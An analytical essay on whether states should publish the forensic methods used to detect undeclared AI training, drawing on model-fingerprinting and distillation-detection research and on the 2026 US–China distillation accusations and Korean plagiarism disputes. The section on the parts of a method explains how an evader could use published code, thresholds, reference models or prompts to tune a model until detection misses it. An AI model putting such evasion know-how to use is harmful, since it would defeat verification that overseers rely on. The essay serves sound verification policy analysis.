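# Publishing or withholding the methods used to detect undeclared AI training

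## AI model forensics and what there is to disclose

AI model forensics is the practice of inferring, from a finished AI model or its outputs, how its developer made it. Most published work deals with copying between companies. If states agree to limit the training of the most capable AI systems, governments may also come to need forensics to check whether other states are complying. They can examine any model that a rival has released to the public, without needing the rival's permission.

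Suppose two states, A and B, have agreed to report every training run above a certain size. B releases a model and declares that its engineers made it by modifying an older model that B had reported. A examines the release and announces that this cannot be true because the model shows undeclared training, meaning a run that B was obliged to report but did not. B denies it. A's conclusion is a forensic finding, and the procedure A used to reach it is a forensic method. Other states now have to decide whether to believe A, and A has to decide how much of the method to show them, knowing that B's engineers will read whatever it publishes.

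### Forensics in verification proposals

Plans for policing such an agreement rely on chips, data centres and people, and give finished models little attention. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, set out six layers of verification: security features inside AI chips, devices that tap the traffic between chips, sensors that record things like power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Forensic examination of released models is not a separate layer, and would fit most easily under national intelligence, which they rate as "harder for third parties to verify".

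Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), examine three goals: locating AI chips, checking that known chips are not running a large training job, and confirming that evaluations test the right model. MIRI's March 2026 *Summary* of the study keeps to the same goals. Harack, Trager and colleagues also put hardware first in *Verification for International AI Governance*. They argue that unilateral checks are of limited use because states cannot reliably see what others compute. They list "model fingerprint attestation" in an appendix on other mechanisms.

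The emphasis on hardware makes sense because an agreement would limit computation, which happens on chips. But most of the hardware schemes need B's cooperation and years of engineering. Baker and colleagues expect the chip-based layers to remain open to circumvention until research makes substantial progress, and Scher and Thiergart warn that covert data centres may be hard to detect. If B trained a model in a covert data centre and then released it, the model might be the first evidence of the training that anyone outside B saw.

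### What a finished model can reveal

A model such as B's is a large file of weights, the numbers a model learns in training. B's model is open-weight, so anyone can download the file. If B had offered it only as an online service, A would have little more than the model's answers and could not run several of the tests below. Developers of open-weight models do not seem to have prepared for this kind of examination. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) found no provenance or forensic techniques in any of the developers' technical reports it examined. Developers may not use such techniques, or they may use them without writing about them.

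A would most like to learn from the weights how much computation went into training them, but nobody appears to have published a way to do this. The usual estimate is C ≈ 6 × N × D, where C is the number of arithmetic operations, N is the number of weights the model uses for each token (a word or fragment of a word), and D is the number of tokens in the training text. A can work out N from the file, but not D. *ÜberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, lists several models with 3 billion weights that were trained on anywhere from 1 trillion to 15 trillion tokens, so models of the same size can differ fifteenfold in compute.

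Researchers therefore get D from the developer. *Limite 1B* (2026), the technical report of a small language model, takes its figures for other companies' models from public reports and model cards. For one model family, it assumes the same token count that the developer gave for the previous generation. *Hugging Carbon* (2026), which estimates emissions from training, also relies on documentation. A state hiding a training run will not report D honestly.

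Training length measurably affects a model's weights. *Diffract* (2026) tracked the overall magnitude of a model's weight matrices during training and found that it peaked at around 100 billion tokens, so the same measurement can correspond to two very different training lengths. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which reviews methods that treat weights as data to learn from, still lists scaling to large models as an open question.

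Attempts to recover the training data have got somewhat further, though on small models and with access to more than the finished model. *WARP* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) estimates the proportions in which a developer mixed different kinds of text when fine-tuning a model, or training an existing model further. It requires the weights from before the fine-tuning and access to the source of the text. On GPT-2-small, a very small model by current standards, its best version missed each proportion by 0.104 on average, compared with 0.154 for guessing equal proportions. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (Morris, Yin and colleagues, 2025) also uses the weights from before and after fine-tuning, and selects public documents that could have had the same effect. On a news-classification task, training on the selected documents gave 80% accuracy, against 65% for randomly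 chosen documents and a benchmark of 88%. Neither method recovers data from pretraining, the long first stage in which a developer trains a model from scratch. A limit on large runs would mainly target that stage.

Distillation, which means training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher), is easier to detect. In *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026) identify the teacher by comparing the student with an earlier version of itself, because examining the student alone proved unreliable. They measure how much better the student predicts each candidate teacher's text than the earlier version did, and the teacher whose text shows the largest improvement is the most likely source. On 19 students that the team distilled, the method picked the right teacher out of four every time. It also picked DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning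 model, out of ten candidates for all seven released models known to have learned from it. When the team hid the teacher's reasoning and kept only its final answers, accuracy fell to zero.

In one of these experiments, the correct teacher ranked first after only 32 training examples. This sensitivity can help A show that B's engineers trained on another model's outputs, but it also makes a distillation finding poor evidence that the run was large, since a few dozen examples are enough to produce one.

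The owner of a model can make distillation easier to catch by planting a watermark, a deliberate signal in the model or its outputs that can be recognised later. *Watermark Basins* (2026) tested this on 1,200 student models. At a false positive rate (the share of innocent models wrongly flagged) of 0.1%, its detector caught 79% of them with one form of watermark and 45% with another. Further training on clean data made the watermark harder to detect in the students' text, but a trace remained in their weights. Watermarking helps A only if A's own developers planted a watermark beforehand and B's engineers then used the watermarked models. *Leave It to the Experts* (2025) reports 100% accuracy for an approach that needs no watermark, but it tested only checkpoints of a single small student model, which is too narrow a test to rely on.

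The most developed tests detect derivation, which means building a model from another model's weights instead of training it from scratch. Derivation was also the issue in the 2026 dispute over Solar Open, a South Korean model. The tests look for a fingerprint, a feature that a model has without anyone planting it and that models derived from it inherit. *Spectral Signatures of Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that fingerprints last because certain statistical patterns in the weights form mainly during pretraining and barely change in later training.

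*From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares six tests of whether one model was derived from another, using 56 models from seven families. The paper's own test, TrFP, runs 200 prompts through a model and records its internal state h after each layer. For each layer, it calculates the relative change in the state (‖h(l+1) − h(l)‖ / ‖h(l)‖), how much this ratio differs from the previous layer's, and how far the state has moved from its starting point. Two models with matching patterns get a similarity score close to 1, and a score of 0.5 or more counts as related.

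| Test | What it compares | Related pairs recognised | Unrelated pairs cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCS | weights | 91.7% | 100% |
| ICS | weights | 93.9% | 100% |
| REEF | internal states | 100% | 0% |
| CREF | internal states | 100% | 2.1% |
| AttnDiff | attention patterns | 100% | 28.6% |
| TrFP | change from layer to layer | 100% | 100% |

The bottom row calls for some caution because the team invented TrFP itself and applied the same cut-off of 0.5 to every test, which suits some of them badly. REEF gave related models an average similarity of 0.889 and unrelated ones 0.728, so a higher cut-off would have improved its results. It would not have fixed them completely, because even after a statistical correction, REEF rated one model as more similar to an unrelated model than to another version of itself.

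Researchers designed these tests for owners who suspect copying and want to show that two models are related. A instead needs to show that B's model is unrelated to the parent B named. The released weights would then have come from a run B did not report, or from a third party, which A would have to rule out. PCS failed to recognise 8.3% of the truly related pairs, and each such error would lead to a false accusation if B's declaration were honest. REEF rated every pair as related, so it could never show that B's declaration was false.

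Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models*, complain that existing methods lack provable limits on their errors. Their alternative lists a model's likely ancestors and guarantees that, given enough prompts, the list will omit a true ancestor no more often than a rate fixed in advance, such as 5%. This is close to the guarantee that an innocent B would ask for. With two true ancestors among 50 candidates, the list contained both 96% of the time. The benchmark had 455 models, but none had more than 3 billion weights, and a treaty on frontier training would cover much larger models.

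### The parts of a method

A can publish some parts of a method and withhold others. Each part is of some use both to a doubter, such as a scientist in a third state who wants to check the finding, and to an evader, a state or developer that alters a model so that the method misses the violation.

At a minimum, A could release the principle behind the method, for instance that a model derived from another keeps that model's layer-by-layer pattern of change. Someone who doubts the finding can then judge whether the inference makes sense and think of innocent explanations for the same pattern. Someone trying to evade detection learns which kind of trace to hide, but cannot easily tell whether they have succeeded.

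Code removes that uncertainty. An evader who has it can privately test an altered model as often as necessary before releasing it. A skeptic can run it on B's model and on models whose history is known, and may find mistakes that no summary would have shown. Tang and colleagues found one in a similarity measure that several of the tests in the table depend on. With 200 samples and large internal states, the measure gave two unrelated sets of random numbers a similarity of 0.976. After a correction, it gave 0.001.

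The disclosable details also include the error rates and the decision threshold, which determines what score justifies an accusation. A doubter needs both to see how close B's model came to the threshold and how many innocent models the method would wrongly flag. Error rates from one setting may not hold in another. Rawat and colleagues found that the best threshold for their own student models, a margin of 0.067, gave the right answer in 85.5% of those cases but in only 53.6% when they applied it unchanged to real-world models. An evader who knows the threshold can work out how much of the trace to remove and avoid the effort of removing more.

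The reference models are the ones A used for comparison or to set the threshold. If A names them, a doubter can ask whether the selection was fair to B, since it can greatly affect the result. Rawat and colleagues tested what happens when the true teacher is missing from the list of candidates, so any detection is false. They found no false detections among 19 students when the threshold was based on students of all the teachers, but five when one teacher's students were left out of the calibration. An evader can also use the names of the reference models to work out which ancestors and teachers A can recognise, and which it probably can't.

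Keyed tests also have a secret part, such as the prompts the examiner gives the model. Tang and colleagues assume an attacker who knows their whole algorithm but has never seen the prompts. If the examiner discloses the prompts, a skeptic can reproduce the exact score and look for signs that they were chosen to suit the accusation. But an evader can then tune a model to those prompts, so the examiner will need new ones for the next case.

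The remaining material is the raw evidence: the model's answers, the score for each prompt, and a record of exactly which file A examined. A doubter can use it to redo the arithmetic and see whether the finding rests on a broad pattern or a few odd results. If the model is open-weight and the code is already public, releasing this evidence gives evaders little extra help, since they could generate the same scores themselves. If the code is still secret, the release may help them more, because a skilled reader could guess at the method from a long table of scores.

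### Three kinds of secrecy

All of these pieces are part of the method, which A discloses or keeps secret when it decides whether to publish. Disputes of this kind also involve secrecy about the source of the evidence and about the model under examination, and the reasons for secrecy differ in each of the three cases.

Secrecy about the source protects how A obtained something. The distillation test of Rawat and colleagues needs an earlier version of the suspect model. Suppose B never released one, and A's intelligence service copied it from a laboratory in B. A could publish all its code, but others could not repeat the test without the earlier version, and releasing that would expose the theft and perhaps the person who helped with it. Intelligence services call what they protect here "sources and methods", where "methods" means ways of obtaining information, not statistical tests. A has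 to consider this second kind of secrecy when deciding whether to publish any forensic method that depends on material it is not supposed to have.

Secrecy about the model under examination protects B, and it is the kind of secrecy of most concern in the verification proposals. Baker and colleagues define confidentiality as protecting sensitive information, especially models, data and code, from unauthorised access. Harack and colleagues describe a "transparency-security tradeoff", in which the openness that would prove a state's compliance also seems to make that state less secure. This tradeoff hardly arises between A and B at first, because B has already published the weights. It arises later if B's best answer to the charge is to open its training records, which would show A how B builds its models.

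## Why a rival state doubts a finding it cannot check

When A accuses B of undeclared training and keeps its method secret, other states hear a serious charge from a government that may profit from it. If they believe A, B may face sanctions, and A may gain an excuse to leave the agreement and train larger models of its own. The case for publishing the method begins with this conflict of interest:

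1. The accuser has an interest in the result.
2. A finding that rests on a hidden method may be true, mistaken or invented.
3. Outsiders cannot tell which it is.
4. They therefore give the finding less weight than they would if they could inspect the method and repeat the test.

The first step in this argument from inspectability usually holds, but a state does not always have an interest in accusing another. A state that wants the agreement to survive has a reason to overlook violations, so other states have more reason to take its accusations seriously.

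An honest accuser can still be mistaken, as Rawat and colleagues found when they applied their threshold to real-world models. An accuser could also invent a finding even if the method works, and secrecy makes that safer because nobody else can run the test and get a different result.

The third step is too strong. Outsiders who cannot inspect a method can still ask whether the accuser has been right before, whether other accusers agree, and whether the details fit what they already know. The answers help them guess whether the finding is true, so they are likely to give it less weight but not ignore it.

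### How much weight the finding loses

Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives an idea of the size of the discount. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 20% chance that B broke the agreement, before hearing from A. Suppose also that A's method catches 90% of real violations. If f is the chance that A would accuse an innocent B, then

P(violation, given the accusation) = (0.20 × 0.90) / (0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × f)

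Suppose, for illustration, that B has broken the agreement in 200 of 1,000 situations like this one, and A catches 180 of those violations. In the other 800, B is innocent. If outside checks have shown that f is 1%, A wrongly accuses B in 8 of those, so 180 of its 188 accusations, or about 96%, are true. An observer who cannot check the method and fears that f is 30% would expect 240 false accusations, so only 180 of 420, or about 43%, would be true.

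A finding at 43% is still useful because it has more than doubled the observer's estimate. It might justify a request for B's training records, but it would be a poor basis for sanctions because B is more likely innocent than guilty.

The value of f covers both mistaken and fabricated accusations. Suppose everyone accepts that the method wrongly flags only 1% of innocent models, but an observer thinks there is a 29% chance that A would accuse B regardless of the test result. The total is again about 30%. A could have the error rate confirmed without revealing the method, for instance through a blind trial, but the observer would still have no assurance that A had reported B's result truthfully unless someone else ran the test on B's model.

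Observers also start with different views of how likely a violation is. An ally of A may already suspect B, while a state friendly to B may think a violation very unlikely.

| Observer's starting estimate | After an accusation, if f is 1% | After an accusation, if f is 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 83% | 14% |
| 20% | 96% | 43% |
| 50% | 99% | 75% |

A's allies may be willing to act on a hidden finding. But the difference between the columns is largest for the states that A most needs to win over. In practice the difference may be even larger, because a state that trusts B will probably also have a higher estimate of f.

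### The accusations of 2026

The closest real case so far is the dispute between the United States and China over distillation, though it involved no treaty. American companies and officials accused Chinese developers of training on the outputs of American models but published little that an outsider could check.

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, published the most detailed of the early accusations in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* on 23 February 2026. It accused three Chinese developers of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

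Anthropic said it had identified the companies with "high confidence" from IP addresses, data attached to the requests, and the infrastructure behind them. In some cases, industry partners had seen the same activity on their own platforms. Some of the request data matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Anthropic also reported that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

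Anthropic said it was publishing "to make the evidence available to everyone with a stake in the outcome". But the post contains only totals, descriptions and one prompt that approximates those the company saw, with no logs. It also includes no error rate for its claim of "high confidence", so readers have to supply their own value of f.

Two other American developers made similar claims that month. According to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*, OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs from OpenAI's models. Lawfare noted that Google reported an attack involving 100,000 queries to its Gemini model.

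The US government took up the charge on 23 April. In a memo to the heads of federal agencies, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused mostly China-based actors of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distill American models. ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’* quotes his claim that they used "tens of thousands of proxy accounts". Kratsios also promised to share intelligence with American AI companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*. Those companies already believed the accusation and needed the intelligence to defend themselves.

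The dispute sharpened in July, after Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that performed well enough to alarm American competitors. On 21 July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a television interview that the United States was "finding watermarks of our U.S. large language models" on many Chinese models, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Eyes Sanctions Over Chinese AI Model ‘Theft’*. The next day, Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5, a leading Anthropic model, to develop K3. He said the government had information indicating this, and alleged that Moonshot had built an internal platform that switched between access methods to avoid detection, according to NDTV's *China Accuses US Of "AI Hegemonism" Amid Row Over Copied Models*.

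Within a day, several AI researchers complained that the officials had given no justification, and called the accusations "political" and "reckless" (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). Randy Xian, who works at Moonshot, pointed out that Fable 5 became public on 1 July and K3 launched on 15 July, and joked that his company must have trained a frontier model in 15 days.

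Xian's argument uses dates that anyone can look up, which gave it an advantage over an accusation based on undisclosed information. It is a good reply to the idea that Moonshot trained K3 on Fable's outputs from the beginning, but it does not rule out training on those outputs in a late round of post-training, the stage after pretraining in which developers refine how a model performs particular tasks. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) that efforts to block distillation mainly affect this stage. The public dates also do not show whether anyone at Moonshot had access to Fable 5 before 1 July.

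On 8 September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns...* (2026). It accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". It lists the models each company allegedly used and says Moonshot took "significant" Fable 5 data to train K3. An Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026), found the advisory more detailed than earlier US accusations.

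Most of this detail is still impossible to check. The entries on DeepSeek and Moonshot give the agencies' conclusions without the logs or tests behind them. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) reports that the advisory does disclose signs by which companies can recognise distillers, including accounts that run around the clock and new subscriptions that immediately reach their maximum usage. Those signs help a company watch its own customers, but they do little for a foreign scientist who wants to know whether K3 learned from Fable 5.

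Outsiders can check parts of the advisory against public facts, and some of those parts are puzzling. It says that DeepSeek distilled a list of models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, months after the first version of R1. DeepSeek released later versions of both models, so the agencies may have meant those, or they may have been careless with dates. Outsiders can't tell which without the underlying evidence.

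China answered on 9 September. Its Commerce Ministry called the allegations groundless and without legal basis and threatened countermeasures, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026). The article, in the state-run newspaper Global Times, adds that the advisory "provided no evidence". *China says US accusations of AI theft are ‘groundless’*, in The Straits Times, reports that a foreign ministry spokeswoman told the United States to stop making "unfounded accusations".

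The ministry had said much the same on 27 July, when it complained that the accusations "lack factual basis and legal grounds", as quoted in The News International's *China vs US tech rivalry escalates*. The Americans published much more detail between the two statements, with no visible effect on the ministry's reply. The Chinese government may be unwilling to accept any evidence, but most of the new detail could not be checked either, so the episode cannot show how Beijing would have responded to evidence its own scientists could test.

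By then, outsiders could at least count the accusers. If several parties reach the same conclusion independently, their findings together should carry more weight than any one alone. In the example above, one accusation with a feared f of 30% raises the probability to 43%, a second independent one would raise it to 69%, and a third to 87%.

But the accusers of 2026 were probably far from independent. Anthropic said in February that it was sharing technical indicators with other AI developers and "relevant authorities", so the agencies may have relied partly on Anthropic's data. The accusers also shared interests. Anthropic argued in its post that distillation strengthens the case for export controls on AI chips, which the company has long supported. A suspicious observer could reasonably treat the series of accusations as little more than one.

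### Account logs and traces in models

Nearly all the evidence the accusers described came from account logs, which record who used a company's service and what they asked. Logs can show that people connected to Moonshot sent millions of suspicious requests to Claude, but they cannot directly show that Moonshot trained K3 on the answers or that K3 is better as a result. Just Security argues for sanctions but concedes that outsiders have difficulty measuring how much capability a distillation campaign adds.

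Publishing the logs would also be only a partial remedy, because Anthropic holds the original records. An outsider who received a copy would have to trust that nobody had edited it or left out customers who behaved the same way for innocent reasons. The logs contain information about those customers, so Anthropic has a reason other than evasion to withhold them.

Moonshot itself published K3, so American, Chinese and Brazilian scientists can all download the same file and run the same test for traces of undeclared training. They don't have to trust the accuser to have preserved the evidence. A state that bases its accusation on an open-weight model can therefore offer a kind of proof that Anthropic could not have offered from its logs, but it gives up this advantage if it keeps the method secret.

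Bessent's remark about watermarks was the only official claim in July to have found evidence in the models themselves, and it was almost impossible to assess because he did not say which models carried a watermark, who had planted it or how anyone had detected it. PetaPixel's *The US is Concerned Over ‘IP Theft’ by Chinese AI Labs* (2026) compared the claim to the earlier case of Stable Diffusion, an image generator that reproduced the watermark of the photo agency Getty Images. Getty's watermark was visible to anyone who looked at the pictures, but a watermark in a language model's text is usually a statistical pattern that requires a detector, and some forms are much harder to detect than others. Bessent may also have been using the word loosely to mean any sign of copying.

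On 3 October, the US Treasury Secretary made a claim that was easier to check. He told Axios that Kimi thinks it is Claude and sometimes says so, and that this was public information, according to a Taiwanese report of the interview, UDN's *美財長：中國AI模型Kimi蒸餾洩漏解放軍武器計畫*. Anyone with a copy of Kimi K3 can ask it repeatedly what it is and count the answers.

Even if the answers confirm what Bessent said, they are weak evidence. A model might call itself Claude because its developer trained it on Claude's outputs, or because its developer collected web pages where other people had posted conversations with Claude. Telling these apart requires knowing how often models that never learned directly from Claude also call themselves Claude. Reproducing a result confirms that the accuser reported it correctly, but not that it supports the accusation.

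A published test might also have failed to settle the case. Rawat and colleagues' method fails without the teacher's reasoning, which American developers try to keep hidden. The advisory alleges that Chinese companies found ways to extract that reasoning. If they did, the test would have been more likely to work.

Chinese users' conversations may have been the most promising evidence for persuading Chinese officials. According to *中驚洩敏感資料憂削弱資訊控制 美提建AI緊急通報機制*, a report in the US Chinese-language newspaper World Journal, Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Moonshot had fed conversations between their own models and users into Claude and trained on Claude's replies. Anthropic said some of the conversations contained sensitive information, and Bessent claimed that the material included Chinese military weapons plans. If Anthropic had shown Chinese officials a few of these conversations,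 the officials could have compared them with Moonshot's records without learning much about how Anthropic detects distillation.

As of early December 2026, there was no obvious public sign that either government had given the other logs or test results. Bessent discussed AI safety in September with He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, but the channel they considered was for reporting AI incidents, not for examining evidence of distillation. Meanwhile, the accusations grew. Anthropic said in September that it had seen nearly 200 million suspicious exchanges, and OpenAI made similar accusations against people associated with Moonshot, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*.

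The best checkable evidence came from Reuters, which in November reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents. It found that Chinese companies were using distillation widely and in increasingly sophisticated ways (Khaleej Times, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, 2026). Anyone who finds the documents can dispute Reuters' reading of them. The documents do not show that Moonshot trained K3 on Fable 5, but they give an observer reason to consider that accusation more likely before weighing the specific evidence for it.

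### The dispute over whether distillation is wrong

China objected to more than the missing evidence. Its Commerce Ministry also said that distillation is a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and accused the United States of a double standard. In July it had claimed that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. At a meeting in Chengdu that month, Chinese officials told their American counterparts that distillation was standard practice. A US official told Reuters that the Chinese officials were open to acting against conduct that amounted to intellectual property theft, but they made no concrete commitments.

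Some Americans had similar doubts. The researchers who objected to Kratsios's claims noted that nobody holds copyright in a model's outputs. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, found it "ironic" that AI companies claim the right to train on public data but restrict distillation of their own models. Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* mentions that Elon Musk admitted in court that his company xAI had trained on OpenAI's outputs. Anthropic calls distillation "widely used and legitimate", but objects to the fraudulent accounts and to companies taking capabilities from competitors. The advisory's list for Moonshot even includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI released for anyone to download.

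Answering one of these objections does not answer the other. Even if Anthropic had proved beyond doubt that Moonshot trained on Claude's outputs, Chinese officials could have accepted the proof and continued to deny any wrongdoing. Moonshot's denial was also narrow. It told a Chinese newspaper that K3's gains came from changes to the model's architecture, which does not rule out using some of Claude's outputs for something else.

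An agreement on training would remove much of this ambiguity. B could not defend an undeclared run as normal industry practice, though it could still argue about what counts as a single run or whether a third party did the training. But most of the dispute would be about facts, so evidence that others can check should count for more under a treaty than it did in 2026.

### Who has to believe the finding

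A reproducible finding could inform B's government about an undeclared run it did not know about, because its own scientists can repeat the test, though B can still deny the result. If the government ordered the run, it already knows the truth, and no evidence from A will change its beliefs. It may be less certain if a company trained the model in secret. The American agencies claimed only "awareness" on the part of the Chinese government, and The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* stressed that this is a weaker charge than direction.

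Publishing the method also makes B's response more informative. If the method is secret, B can do little more than deny the charge, whether it is innocent or guilty, so other states learn almost nothing from the denial. If the method is public, an innocent B can try to show what went wrong. Its scientists might run the test on models whose history everyone accepts and find that it wrongly flags some. A guilty B can also look for errors, and might find some in a poor method, but it will have more trouble explaining away a sound one.

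Undecided states are a separate and often more important audience, since A may need their votes or their help with sanctions. Many will have no forensic analysts and will listen to scientists they trust, in their own universities or elsewhere. Those scientists can say little about a method they have not seen. In July 2026, the researchers who criticised Kratsios could fault the lack of justification, but they had no analysis to examine. If he had published one, they might have defended it or found a mistake in it, and either would have helped an undecided government.

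A's own institutions may require less proof. To put a company on the Entity List, which restricts its access to American technology, the US Commerce Department needs only "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts". Just Security considers this a low threshold and thinks the February disclosures probably met it. The government can also use controls that do not require proof of distillation, such as the November 2026 rule restricting Chinese companies' access to computing power in overseas data centres. If A can hurt B enough on its own, it has less reason to give up a secret to persuade anyone else. But joint sanctions, or a ruling under the agreement, would require other states to accept the finding.

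Even when everyone can inspect a detection method, states must still decide how much doubt they will tolerate. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) gives the example of the 1963 nuclear test-ban talks, in which the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. Seismologists could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, but each government chose its number according to how much uncertainty it would accept, rather than deriving it from seismology. The treaty signed that year did not cover underground tests.

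The same talks showed how real technical problems can serve political ends. A state could muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a large cavity, but how well this would work depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction. According to Daley, opponents of a ban could stress the assumptions most favourable to cheating, while supporters could stress how hard the trick would be. B's friends could use a published error rate in the same way, saying that a 1% chance of a false accusation is too high, and A's friends might reply that no method will ever do better.

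This limits what publication can achieve, but the method's quality still matters. B's friends could dismiss a finding much more easily if the method had a 30% error rate than if it had a 1% rate, and more easily still if nobody outside A had confirmed the rate. It would help if the parties agreed on the required standard before anyone made an accusation. Under Daley's proposal, they would agree in advance on what counts as a significant breach and what follows from it, which would make it harder for either side to change the standard after seeing the result.

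## What outside checking does to a published method

When a party reports an error rate for its own detection method, outsiders can trust that figure only as much as they trust the party. If the party publishes the method, outsiders can check it themselves, but how much they learn depends on how they check it.

The easiest check is to rerun the published code on the model it was used to test. This can confirm the score, but it also repeats any mistakes in the code. It is better for another team to write its own code from the published description or try a different test on the same model. If the results agree, a programming error is unlikely, though both teams may still rely on the same false assumption, for instance that unrelated models never score this high.

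Neither check produces an error rate, because whether B is innocent is still in dispute. To count false accusations, someone has to run the method on many models already known to be innocent. Without that, a score is hard to interpret. A similarity of 0.97 is strong evidence if unrelated models usually score 0.3, but worthless if they usually score 0.96.

### The Solar Open dispute

On 1 January 2026, Ko Suk-hyun, who runs the South Korean startup Sionic AI, published a score of this kind, apparently without checking what unrelated models would get. He was accusing Upstage, another Korean company, which had released the open-weight language model Solar Open 100B. Upstage was one of five teams in a government project to build Korean foundation models, whose rules required each team to train its model from scratch.

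Ko claimed that Upstage had derived Solar Open from GLM-4.5-Air, a model by the Chinese company Zhipu AI. He compared the two models' LayerNorm parameters, which help keep a model's internal values within a steady range. He found a cosine similarity of 96.8% in some parts of the models, according to Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*.

Cosine similarity measures whether two lists of numbers, treated as vectors, point in the same direction:

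cos(x, y) = Σ xᵢyᵢ / (‖x‖ × ‖y‖)

A score of 100% means that the directions are identical. The 96.8% score is not strong evidence of copying, because LayerNorm parameters tend to be positive numbers clustered around a similar value, and any two lists like that point in roughly the same direction.

Suppose the entries in both lists have mean m and spread (standard deviation) s, and the lists are otherwise independent. The product of two matching entries is then m² on average, while the square of a single entry is m² + s² on average. The number of entries cancels out, which leaves

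cosine similarity ≈ m² / (m² + s²)

If m is 1 and s is 0.18, the answer is 1/1.0324, or about 0.97. These illustrative values do not come from either model, but they show that two lists with nothing in common can score as high as Ko's did.

The remedy is to subtract each list's mean before comparing them. This gives the Pearson correlation, which is close to zero for independent lists. A LayerNorm list for Solar Open has 4,096 entries, one for each dimension of the model's internal state, so chance alone would typically produce a correlation of about 1/√4096, or 0.016. Upstage calculated Pearson correlations and said it found no shared pattern, according to KoreaTechDesk. Lim Sung-bin, a professor of statistics at Korea University, said that cosine similarity alone cannot establish plagiarism.

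Rerunning Ko's comparison would only have confirmed the 96.8%. Running it on a few unrelated models would have exposed the flaw.

Besides disputing the statistics, Upstage held a public session in Seoul on 2 January. Digital Today reported that about 70 people from industry and government attended and about 2,000 others watched online. Upstage's chief executive, Kim Sung-hoon, presented training logs and checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different stages of training. In the logs, the model's error started high and gradually fell, as expected when training begins from random weights. If Upstage had started from GLM-4.5-Air's weights, the error would normally have started much lower.

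Some of Kim's other arguments were weaker. He said that the disputed parameters made up only 0.0004% of the model, and that this showed the other 99.9996% was completely different. The percentage is about right, since two LayerNorm lists in each of the model's 48 layers would contain roughly 393,000 of its 102.6 billion weights. But it only measures how much of the model Ko compared, so it can't show that the rest is different. A match in a small part of a model can also be good evidence of copying if unrelated models never match there.

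Kim also said that Solar Open's tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens, shared only about 80,000 of its 196,000 entries with the Chinese model's. This suggests that Upstage built its own tokenizer, but a developer can fit a new tokenizer to an old model. Zhang and Goldstein (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, fitted a new tokenizer to a small model from Alibaba's Qwen family and then trained the model further. Their test for whether one model derives from another could not identify the original after 1.6 billion tokens of further training, but identified it easily after 3.3 billion.

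Ko apologised on 3 January. He said he had thought it right to alert the public quickly, before further internal checks and cross-verification. A machine learning researcher at the Korean company Kakao had meanwhile posted his own conclusion that Upstage had not derived Solar Open from GLM-4.5-Air. The science minister praised the debate as healthy, and KoreaTechDesk reported that his ministry would verify the model again.

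Upstage's *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) soon gave outsiders more to check. It describes a plan to train on 20 trillion tokens in three months with 480 Nvidia B200 chips, with the model using 12 billion weights per token. By the formula C ≈ 6 × N × D, this takes about 1.4 × 10²⁴ operations, or roughly 390 trillion per second from each chip. That is well below the B200's advertised peak, so the plan is at least physically plausible. Upstage also says it kept part of its design close to GLM-4.5 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which would explain some resemblance between the models even if no weights were copied.

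Outsiders still had to trust that the logs were genuine, but forging three months of logs and matching checkpoints would be much harder than issuing a denial.

### The Pangu dispute

Six months earlier, a better test had produced a less conclusive result. In July 2025, a group calling itself the Honest AGI Community accused Huawei of building its open-weight model Pangu Pro MoE from Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 14B. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025), which made the accusation, lists six names but no institution apart from the group itself. The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims* described the analysis as anonymous. Nobody could check whether the accusers had been right before, so the accusation depended almost entirely on the method.

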